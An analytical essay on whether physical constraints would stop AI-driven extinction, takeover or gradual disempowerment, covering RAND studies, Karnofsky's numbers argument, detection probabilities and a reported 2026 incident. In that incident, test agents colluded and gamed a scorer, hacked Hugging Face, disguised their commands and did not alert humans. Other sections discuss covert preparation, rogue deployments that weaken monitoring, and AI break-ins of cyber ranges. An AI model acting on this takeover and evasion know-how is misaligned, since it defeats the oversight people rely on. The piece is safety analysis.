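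To cause extinction, the system must meet every one of these physical requirements, so blocking any one is enough to stop it. Extinction is therefore the outcome that material constraints can best prevent.

The need to control physical systems is a weaker barrier than it may appear. Weapons and chemical plants already exist, so an AI system would have to get control of them rather than build them. It could break into computers or persuade the people who operate the equipment, or somebody could put it in charge. According to the study, an AI system could also act physically through capable robots or with people's help. A persuasive enough system could therefore manage without robots for some time.

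An AI system that still relied on people to keep its infrastructure running could not manage once large numbers of them had died. The study finds that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" in a severe enough pandemic, so the system would lose its electricity before it could deal with the survivors. This is the strongest material obstacle in the study, and it lasts until there is what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population.

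### Gaining control without killing most people

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that the RAND team had studied the wrong event. People who seize power show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and they seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. An AI system could take control the same way and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if that was its aim. On this argument, the number of people who could survive a nuclear winter has little bearing on the risk.

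RAND's team set out to investigate only extinction, and the Observatory has not named a method they overlooked. The findings hold up as an answer to whether an AI system could kill everyone outright, but they do not show that humanity would remain in charge.

The Observatory's main example is the Dutch surrender of May 1940, which came after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about one in every 7,800 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

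The death toll is a poor measure of the force involved, though. When the bombs fell, German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and were already in Rotterdam, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch surrendered to an army they could not stop. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, and as a share of the population that was six or seven times the Dutch toll, but no German army had crossed the Channel and the British did not surrender.

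An AI system would therefore need something to do the work of the army, and on this point the comparison with 1940 is less favourable to the Observatory. The Dutch could not reach Germany's factories and fuel, but people supply and repair the data centres that AI systems run in, and can disconnect them. The Dutch commanders also had somebody to surrender to, and could expect the bombing to stop if they did. People would have less reason to trust a promise to stop from an AI system whose aims they did not understand.

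During the occupation, the Germans governed largely through Dutch civil servants, most of whom stayed in their jobs, so the occupiers needed far fewer of their own people than it takes to run a country. An AI system might rule through existing officials and companies in the same way. It might also get some of the necessary force from people, by gaining the backing of one government's army or operating weapons that a military had already handed over to it.

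The occupation also shows how much easier killing becomes once the killers control the country. The occupiers used Dutch population registers and help from Dutch police to deport most of the country's Jews, which they could not have done from outside. They murdered more than 100,000 of them, about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population.

But the Dutch government escaped to London and carried on the war, and Allied armies ended the occupation in 1945. A worldwide takeover would leave no free countries to liberate the others, but it would also be harder to achieve, because the AI systems would have to subdue or win over every major power instead of one small neighbour.

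### Whether an AI system in control would have a deadline

The Observatory argues that a system in control could take billions of years to carry out its plans, because people would be unlikely to regain control. This is true if the system's position is secure. If it still relies on people to run its power stations, they might overthrow it, so it has to prevent that until machines can take over the work.

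If people have a 5 percent chance of regaining control in any given year, the probability that the system is still in charge after *n* years is 0.95^*n*, which is 60 percent after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. If a takeover happened today, a system facing those odds would probably stay in charge until machines could replace people on Cotra's timeline of about ten years, but probably not on Lee's timeline of fifty.

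An AI regime with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown each year would have a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years. The yearly chance would also change over time. A ruler who controls communications, policing and the economy may become harder to remove every year, and many human dynasties have lasted for centuries while depending entirely on their subjects' labour. Slow robotics therefore gives people longer to reverse a takeover, but the value of that time depends on how firmly the AI systems hold power.

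### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent or inventing a weapon nobody can resist, though descriptions of AI takeover often feature both. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate against humanity, and asks whether they could win if each were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely.

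The argument relies on the fact that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. After training, the developer still has the chips and can use them to run copies:

number of copies running for a year = computing power used in training / computing power to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky used estimates from an earlier report by Cotra to arrive at several hundred million copies of an AI system. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, which they or their owners could use to rent more computers, so the number of copies might grow into the billions.

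The estimated number of copies also depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, which is uncertain. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, there would still be several million copies, roughly the number of people in the American forces. They would need no new factories, since they would run on the chips used to train them.

A population like this would still have no bodies. Karnofsky compares it to an equally large population of skilled people on another planet who want to defeat humanity and can act only through the internet. They could pay, deceive or threaten people, or make them genuine offers. Companies and armies might also have given them machines to operate, for profit or military advantage. In Karnofsky's default scenario, people do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, and the systems behave well until they are strong enough to act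 together.

People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but expects that some of them would obtain computers and property safe from shutdown, perhaps through human allies who owned them on paper. Competing companies and governments would each have their own AI systems, which might keep one another in check, but Karnofsky argues that this balance would fail if the systems cooperated against people. That cooperation is a large assumption, because systems from different developers might have different aims, and some might report the others.

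### The practical steps that takeover stories leave out

One critic of Karnofsky, Cotra and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that their scenarios overlook practical difficulties. The critic argued that adding more minds does not by itself speed up science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress. New weapons also need precision factories, particular raw materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by building things. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out.

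This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI system to order a few ingredients and have a world-conquering technology within months. It is a much weaker reply to Karnofsky, whose argument requires only existing weapons and equipment. It also mostly suggests that material constraints would slow a catastrophe rather than prevent it. The critic expects that even an advanced system would need years to build a new kind of factory, but grants that none of the difficulties is necessarily impossible to overcome.

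The critic's doubts about persuasion apply more directly to Karnofsky's argument. Leaders such as Napoleon won followers through personal presence and accomplishments, which an AI communicating by text or video would lack. A human front man could betray it. Governments could freeze its money and, if it held territory, blockade it. Even Vladimir Putin, with an army, a treasury and a nuclear arsenal, cannot impose his will on Ukraine.

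These obstacles are serious for an AI system that starts with nothing and has to win followers openly. They matter less if companies and governments have already given AI systems access to their accounts, equipment and decisions, because the people carrying out the instructions might believe they were just doing their jobs. The critic also doubted that AI systems would learn to manipulate people. The experiment in which human feedback made systems more convincing but no more correct suggests that training can unintentionally teach some manipulation, although misleading an evaluator about an answer falls far short of leading a political movement.

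Nobody has a tested theory of how a large population of software agents might gain power. Military science covers wars, and political scientists study elections and coups, but no field covers this question. Karnofsky's argument shows that superweapons are not obviously necessary, but not that a few hundred million AI remote workers would win.

### Routes through existing infrastructure

A takeover needs little new industry if AI systems can use what already exists, including data centres, payment systems, factories, armed forces and billions of workers. To use these, AI systems would need access, money or authority, none of which depends on how fast a robot factory can be built.

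RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, describes an exercise built around a case of this sort. It was run four times, with participants playing senior American national security officials. About a week into the scenario, the players learned that a cyberattack was the work of uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies, militaries and society, and their motives were unknown. The scenario involves no robot armies or new factories, though it is evidence of what its designers find worth preparing for, not of what will happen.

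Researchers can more easily test how well AI systems break into computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help, although its designers had not planted a way in. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

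*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Attacks this cheap are hard to limit through scarcity, since a chip shortage that made computing ten times as expensive would raise the cost to only $1,680.

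*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. It was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. The models had one narrow goal, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

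Zero Energy also contained no machinery. Taking over a company's computers does not give a system the ability to run a power station, let alone repair one. Other tests have come a little closer to showing that ability. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios involving industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports research with similar implications for utilities.

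Attacks on industry seldom reach the machines. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review of roughly forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026, of which only a handful did. Those attackers differed from the others mainly in how well they understood the physical process. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. The need to understand a process is a barrier, but not a material one, and AI systems may be able to acquire that knowledge faster than they could acquire factories.

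Sabotage is also much easier than control. An intruder can wreck equipment remotely, but somebody has to be on site to rebuild it. AI systems could threaten sabotage to extort concessions. Attacking the power grid might cut off their own electricity, though, so that threat would be most credible from systems with a separate supply.

### What each outcome demands

Arguments about AI risk often fail to distinguish between different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. These outcomes have such different physical requirements that an obstacle to one may barely affect another.

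| Outcome | Physical requirements | What material constraints can do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Means of killing almost everyone, including isolated groups, and machines that keep running without people | Block it for as long as AI systems depend on people |
| Takeover | Computers safe from shutdown, and enough force or human help to make people comply | Give people leverage, which works only if they use it |
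| Irreversible loss of control | Systems that people cannot remove, or can remove only at extreme cost | Block very little, and sometimes make recovery harder |

AI systems' dependence on people protects against extinction but not reliably against takeover, because people might keep working for them under threat, for wages, or without knowing who was giving the orders. The *point of no return*, after which people can no longer change the outcome, could therefore come long before anyone dies. Suppose AI systems gain secure control in year 5, become self-sufficient through robots in year 30, and let humanity die out in year 40. The shortage of robots would have kept humanity alive for at least 25 years after the takeover, but people would have had no way to undo it.

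The Dutch example shows that a takeover without superweapons still needs force, or people willing to supply it. A shortage of military robots would be an obstacle to AI systems that had no human backing. It would matter much less if armed forces already relied on AI to select targets and fly drones, or if a government had sided with the systems. Material constraints rule out some takeovers, but not those in which people provide the physical capability.

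Irreversible loss of control can require even less. AI agents that spread through the world's computers would only have to be too disruptive to remove, and could manage that without governing anyone or defeating an army. Suppose the only reliable way to remove them were to shut down and replace most of the world's data centres. Governments might accept the disruption if the new chips took six months to make. But if the chips took ten years, hospitals, banks and power companies would have to manage without their computers for that long, and governments might decide to live with the agents instead.

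## Whether a slow takeover would be noticed and stopped

Slow robotics and dependence on human workers give people time to notice a takeover and stop it, but that time can run out long before the takeover is complete.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people should plan around the point of no return, the day they can no longer reduce the risk significantly. He thinks this earlier date matters more than the day of the takeover itself, when AI systems hold political power and control the use of force. The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point about climate change, whose effects arrive long after people could have prevented them.

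In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a company has a superhuman AI system that it keeps contained but can't align, and competitors who don't believe in the danger are about to build and release their own. Conquest might still take years, but nobody has a way to prevent it. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that people don't listen to warnings.

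People could lose the ability to stop an AI takeover before anyone builds a robot factory. Suppose they lose it in year 5, the point of no return, and AI systems complete the takeover in year 8. If a shortage of robots doubles the time between the two, the takeover ends in year 11, and people run their own affairs for three more years but still can't stop it. If a shortage of chips instead doubles the time before the point of no return, people get five more years in which they could solve alignment or agree to stop. A shortage of robots could also delay the point of no return if people can switch the systems off until robots replace human workers. But if people have already lost that ability for political reasons, the shortage only postpones the harm.

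Kokotajlo allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years rather than on a single date, and that the loss may already have begun. If so, a year of delay is worth more the earlier it comes, because people still have more influence to use. Kokotajlo now advocates deliberate delay, and Lawfare has discussed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal he and colleagues wrote for delaying superintelligence.

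### Whether slow progress keeps rivals level

One reason to expect people to keep their influence is that a slow takeoff would involve many companies and countries. If they all improved together, none could get far enough ahead to take over the world. Bostrom calls a lead that large a *decisive strategic advantage*.

Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starting from Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads of that size. Leaks might not speed up as much as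 progress does, because the same kinds of people and institutions would still be keeping the secrets. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

Kokotajlo later withdrew an important step in his argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that a lead measured in years shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. If a company has 100 secret ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 50 a year, the company is two years ahead. If the rival starts discovering 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put the company only about ten weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay two years ahead. Keeping that many secret ideas ahead is hard if most of the company's progress comes from public research that the rival can also use.

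Kokotajlo's original comparison, which imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910, also leaves out supplies. Cut off from its trading partners, Germany would soon have run short of materials, however good its aircraft. A company with the best AI system likewise depends on chipmakers and power companies that could refuse to serve it.

Still, Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. It might gain control of its government through lobbying and other political means instead of war, and AI systems might control the company by then. So competition makes a decisive advantage less likely in a slow takeoff but doesn't rule it out, and the other companies may not recognise what is happening in time to resist.

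### Traces and the chance of staying hidden

The best argument that a slow takeover would be stopped is that preparing for one leaves traces. Suppliers keep invoices, helpers talk, and computers use electricity that somebody pays for. To hide these traces, an AI system would need the skill at deception that RAND's team listed.

A computational physicist has made a detailed version of this argument in response to a scenario in which an AI system emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and receives the parts of a tiny factory. The plan takes days only if the AI can calculate everything correctly in advance, and the computing time for such calculations rises steeply with the number of electrons. In one of the physicist's examples, an accurate method for predicting a property of a material takes 100 minutes on a supercomputer for 100 electrons, about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000.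 Better methods would help, but the AI would probably have to run experiments as well. It would then need to rent premises, hire staff and invent a cover story, and each failed experiment would give someone another chance to become suspicious.

A simple formula expresses the advantage people get from time. If people detect hidden preparation at a constant rate *h*, then

P(still undetected after time *T*) = e^(−*hT*)

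At a detection rate of 5 percent a month, a system has about a 90 percent chance of staying hidden for two months, a 30 percent chance for two years, and a 1 in 400 chance for ten years. If detection worked this way in practice, a shortage of robots that stretched preparation from months to years would prevent most takeovers.

A slower takeover is more likely to be detected only if the extra time creates more opportunities for detection, and sometimes it doesn't. If a plan requires 20 suspicious purchases, each with a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the AI has a 36 percent chance of completing them all undetected, whether it takes a month or a decade. Extra time does raise the risk when the plan could be exposed at any moment, as with a secret data centre that draws power every day or a helper who might confess.

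To be noticed, preparation also has to look different from ordinary business. AI systems that already order parts, hire contractors and manage data centres for their owners could prepare without doing anything unusual. Suppose there is an even chance that preparation looks entirely normal, so that *h* is zero, and that otherwise people have a 5 percent chance of detecting it each month. The chance of staying hidden is then 65 percent after two years and just over 50 percent after ten.

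Finally, people have to act on what they find. If only one discovery in five leads anyone to stop the system, and the discoveries are independent, a 5 percent monthly chance of detection gives only a 1 percent monthly chance of stopping it. The system then has a 79 percent chance of running for two years without being stopped. An incident in July 2026 suggests that getting people to act can be the hardest condition to meet.

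### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) learned in six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The test measured how well agents could break into software using a particular flaw. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a few began assigning work to the others.

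Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they tried to learn how to fool the scorer. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about the scorer. Many recognised that this was outside their task, but their ethical doubts rarely stopped them. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

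People noticed what the agents were doing several times before they stopped it. The dates below come mostly from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
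| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store | OpenAI took the store offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert pointed OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in the test | OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the test |

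Agents had first left each other messages in mid-May, and OpenAI staff noticed the activity three times in the two months between then and the attack. If that rate were typical, agents would have only a 5 percent chance of going unnoticed for two months. Detection was much faster than in the 5-percent-a-month example, but none of the three discoveries permanently stopped the activity. The agents had a new message board running a day after testing resumed. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for its response did not recognize the significance of the messages, and that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

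The attack came to light only because it had an outside victim. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and recognised that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind it, but did not know whose agents they were. The agents had broken into OpenAI earlier, but the public learned of that even later, when OpenAI researchers described it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). AI systems that confined themselves to their developer's computers would leave no outside victim to report the attack.

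The incident is weak evidence about AI systems that are trying to take over. The agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people, so more careful agents would be harder to detect. But OpenAI ran the test without the automated review it uses in its products, and that review flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later applied it to records of the incident. OpenAI has since said it will monitor agents' written reasoning more widely.

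Monitoring on this scale depends on AI, however. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits to study roughly a week of activity, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. LessWrong commenters discussing the report under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed out that one AI analysis had played down an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour. The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had disguised which commands they ran in about 7 percent of those the investigators examined. The disguises were small tests meant to fool the scorer, but they altered the same records that people would read.

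### An AI system that waits

More capable agents might also hide for longer. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises a takeover in which an AI system improves itself and then begins *covert preparation*. It works out a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes from human control before it acts openly. *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly assumes that a superintelligent system would give people no cause for concern until it was confident that its attack would succeed.

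Such a system might not need to prepare in secret. It could behave well while people built everything it needed, as in Karnofsky's default scenario. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that doesn't age could hold back for longer than people usually plan ahead. In the formula, *h* would be close to zero for the whole wait, so slow industry would lengthen the wait without making the system easier to catch.

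Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how this could begin inside an AI company. Agents set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies that run on the company's computers outside its control. They weaken the monitoring and recruit later, more capable models. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, and governments and militaries also come to depend on them. Writing in August, Cotra expected leading models to be capable of the first step within six months, and doubted there would be another warning as clear as the July attack. The later steps are much more speculative. They require the agents to keep a common purpose across several generations of models, whereas the July agents were pursuing test scores over a few days.

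The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a system could keep pretending to share human values. Keeping lies consistent with each other gets complicated, so he thinks a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, calls the resulting scenario a *sordid stumble*, in which an early system that tries to deceive people slips up while it is still too weak to do much harm.

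If Goertzel is right, a slow takeoff is safer because it gives weak systems more time to slip up before strong ones arrive. The July agents did reveal themselves early, but they weren't trying to convince anyone that they were harmless, so their failure to stay hidden shows little about how hard it would be to do so. The extra time also helps only if the slip-ups lead people to fix the cause.

### Why it might not be able to wait

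A system that waits to take over also has to remain in use until its opportunity comes. AI companies replace their models often, and a successor might have different aims. Suppose developers replace a system at an average rate of once a year. After two years, it has about a 14 percent chance of still being in use. If it would then have a 40 percent chance of taking over, waiting gives it about the same odds as an attempt today with a 5 percent chance of success.

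Material constraints make waiting even less attractive. If robots won't be good enough for ten years, the system has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting until they are. It can attempt a takeover while it is weak and people can still shut it down, or it can give up. This is one way slowness could prevent a takeover. Waiting also carries the risk that another company's AI system, with different aims, might gain control first. But the pressure to act early could also push a system into a reckless attempt that does great damage even if it fails.

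All this assumes that a system can no longer achieve its aims once developers replace it. That might be wrong if the successor has similar aims. In July, an agent that was running out of computing budget passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. Agents that behave like this towards their successors would have less reason to hurry. But the agents in these examples came from the same or similar models and had similar tasks, so it is unclear whether they would do as much for a model with different training.

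Developers can therefore increase the pressure by making successive models less alike and by preventing each model from influencing the next one's training. Rapid replacement helps much less if the old model largely builds the new one.

### Bargaining with an AI system

People could also offer a misaligned system something it wants in return for revealing itself or cooperating. Such an offer is more promising while AI systems depend on human labour, because a takeover attempt is then more likely to fail.

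Suppose an AI system gets nothing if its takeover attempt fails and is neutral about risk. It should prefer a deal to an attempt if the deal's value, as a share of what it would gain by winning, is greater than its chance of success. With a 5 percent chance of winning, it should accept a deal worth 10 percent of victory. If robots later raise its chance to 60 percent, people would have to offer more than 60 percent. Slower progress in robotics would keep a small offer sufficient for longer.

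People also have to find the deal worth accepting. If both sides wanted exactly the same resources and cared only about average outcomes, a deal good enough for the system would leave people worse off than taking the risk. But people would reasonably give up more than their average expected loss to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, as they do when they buy insurance, and a failed takeover could also be very destructive. The system might also want something people could easily provide, such as computing time for a project that harms nobody.

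Trust is harder to arrange. People can't easily check whether a system has revealed everything or will keep its side of the bargain. A company might promise a system resources, but its next chief executive or a government could overturn that promise. Mutual dependence helps. People can supply electricity and repairs month by month while the system does useful work, and either side can stop if the other cheats. That arrangement lasts only as long as both sides need each other, so robots that can replace human workers would undermine it.

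How people treat the AI systems they catch also affects whether other systems come forward. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the main model involved, encrypted it and denied access even to its own researchers. One LessWrong commenter worried that this would teach future AI systems to avoid getting caught. Leaving the model in use would have been hard to justify, but OpenAI kept a copy, so it could in principle promise that, once it was safe, it would restore a model that had cooperated.

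The July agents might have accepted a much simpler deal. Many were trying to get a passing score on impossible tasks, and some of the few that thought of alerting people saw no way to do it. OpenAI could have given agents a channel for reporting broken tasks and credit for using it. That would have taken little effort and removed one motive for cheating, though it would do little to satisfy a system seeking lasting power.

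## How people could lose control without a takeover attempt

People could lose control gradually, without a takeover attempt that would give them something to detect, resist or bargain with. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this process, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less. For example, a company might replace some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better, without anyone intending the overall result. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI system seeking power.

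People have often lost influence over institutions and won it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The second condition is much harder to establish than the first. Both could be true while people remained numerous and prosperous.

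### What makes institutions serve people

Companies need people as workers and customers. Workers can strike or leave, and they spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work for less, people lose influence both as workers and as customers, and more of what the economy makes goes to other buyers, such as companies that want chips and power stations. Companies also leave people out of decisions about hiring and investment, since a company that waits for a manager to check every choice falls behind one that doesn't.

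Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and those people can refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds instead of firing on them, and the tsar abdicated within days. AI could weaken this dependence by generating most of the taxable income and doing the work of officials, police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing ones mean.

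Until now, culture has needed people to create it and pass it on. Beliefs that stopped people from working or raising children tended to die out with their followers. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are bad for people without becoming poorer or weaker. AI systems could also produce most of what people read and watch. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how AI assistants can disempower their users, adds that teams of people and AI might drive out purely human work because they are more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well.

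A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Suppose AI replaces most of a country's office workers. The government now gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to give those companies what they ask for. The companies can pay for large amounts of persuasive material in favour of faster automation, and voters who believe it won't object to the next round. Meanwhile, the people who lost their jobs come to depend on payments from the government, which now needs less of its revenue from their wages.

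David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, compared this in an interview to the decline of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also mentioned the kings who became figureheads, but the monarchy is a poor example of losing power without a fight. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed in 1649, and James II lost the throne in 1688 after defying Parliament. Their fates gave later kings good reason to give way peacefully.

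### Why scarce robots protect people only for a while

As long as robots are scarce, companies and governments still depend on human workers and soldiers, which gives people some protection. Binder thinks a rush to build robots could at first draw more people into factories, so workers might even gain bargaining power for a time. But companies and governments have strong reasons to end this dependence. The threat of strikes gives employers a reason to buy robots, and a shortage of robots makes building them more profitable.

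Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from developing or importing the technology. Binder may be too pessimistic, because robot factories are large and visible and depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, which makes a ban on them easier to enforce than a ban on software. But the ban would have to hold indefinitely, and there would always be an incentive to break it.

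Full automation would also make states less dependent on their people. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and an automated economy could make weapons without workers and use them with very few soldiers. A small country with many machines could outgun a populous one. If output doubled every year, as Binder estimates it could, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. At home, a government that needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", and rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their citizens.

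*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. Both are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little say in government, which is closer to what gradual disempowerment might look like. Oil money doesn't always weaken citizens' say in government. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and full automation would end those needs too.

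People could lose some kinds of influence even while robots are scarce, because AI can draft laws, choose investments and make films using only chips and electricity. Even workers the economy couldn't do without, such as those Davidson and Hadshar imagine taking instructions through an earpiece, would no longer make many of the decisions.

### Why people might not take control back

People could in principle reverse any of these changes. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano explains why they might not see the need. Trial and error makes AI very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and much less good at goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. When people notice that a measure has gone wrong, they can fix it. But as institutions become more complex, people hand that job to AI systems too, and judge the systems' success by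 yet another measure. A police force might end up suppressing complaints. An investor might own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers only pretended to carry out the investor's wishes.

People really would be getting richer for a while, and Christiano suspects there may never be a moment when most of them agree that things have gone wrong. Catching small failures early could make this worse, because people might then never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to make them act. Leaders who did try to act might find that their orders no longer had any effect. For example, if an automated army ignored a general's order, the general would have only that army to respond with.

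MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's, adds that switching AI off becomes more harmful over time. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, and adopting AI raises that to 200. Removing the AI would then mean 100 more deaths a week, even though that death rate was normal not long before. Each better system would make removal more harmful still. Electricity was already hard to switch off by 1931, when the American government considered cutting it nationwide for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights.

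Governments do sometimes make far greater sacrifices than that. In the spring of 2020, many closed schools and much of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19. But they were responding to deaths that people could count, and gradual disempowerment might not produce anything as obvious.

### Arnold's case that a gentle takeoff still ends badly

Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, goes further in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), a reply to people who expect business roughly as usual, only faster, with humanity muddling through. Arnold grants for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI turns out to be somewhat nice, that experiments on weaker systems give useful information about stronger ones, and that automated defences stop any system that tries to grow out of control. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would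 still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. Some might instead upload their minds to computers, perhaps unwillingly, or change themselves faster than they would like to keep up.

The argument also makes some less cheerful assumptions:

- Many powers compete, and no authority or agreement can restrain them all.
- Nobody fully solves alignment early enough to build safeguards that last.
- Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
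- At least one line of digital minds is *grabby*, meaning that it spreads as fast as it can and its descendants do the same.
- The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources.

At first there is plenty for everyone, so AI systems can afford to leave the Earth alone. But the systems that expand fastest make up a growing share of the total. Let *p* be the share that is grabby at the start, and *d* the gap between its yearly growth rate and everyone else's. After *t* years,

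grabby share / remaining share = *p*/(1 − *p*) × e^(*dt*)

If grabby systems start at 1 percent of the total and grow 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they make up half of it after 46 years. If material constraints halve that difference in growth rates, it takes 92 years. Once unclaimed resources run out, these systems can grow further only by taking what others have, and people would be among the easiest to take from.

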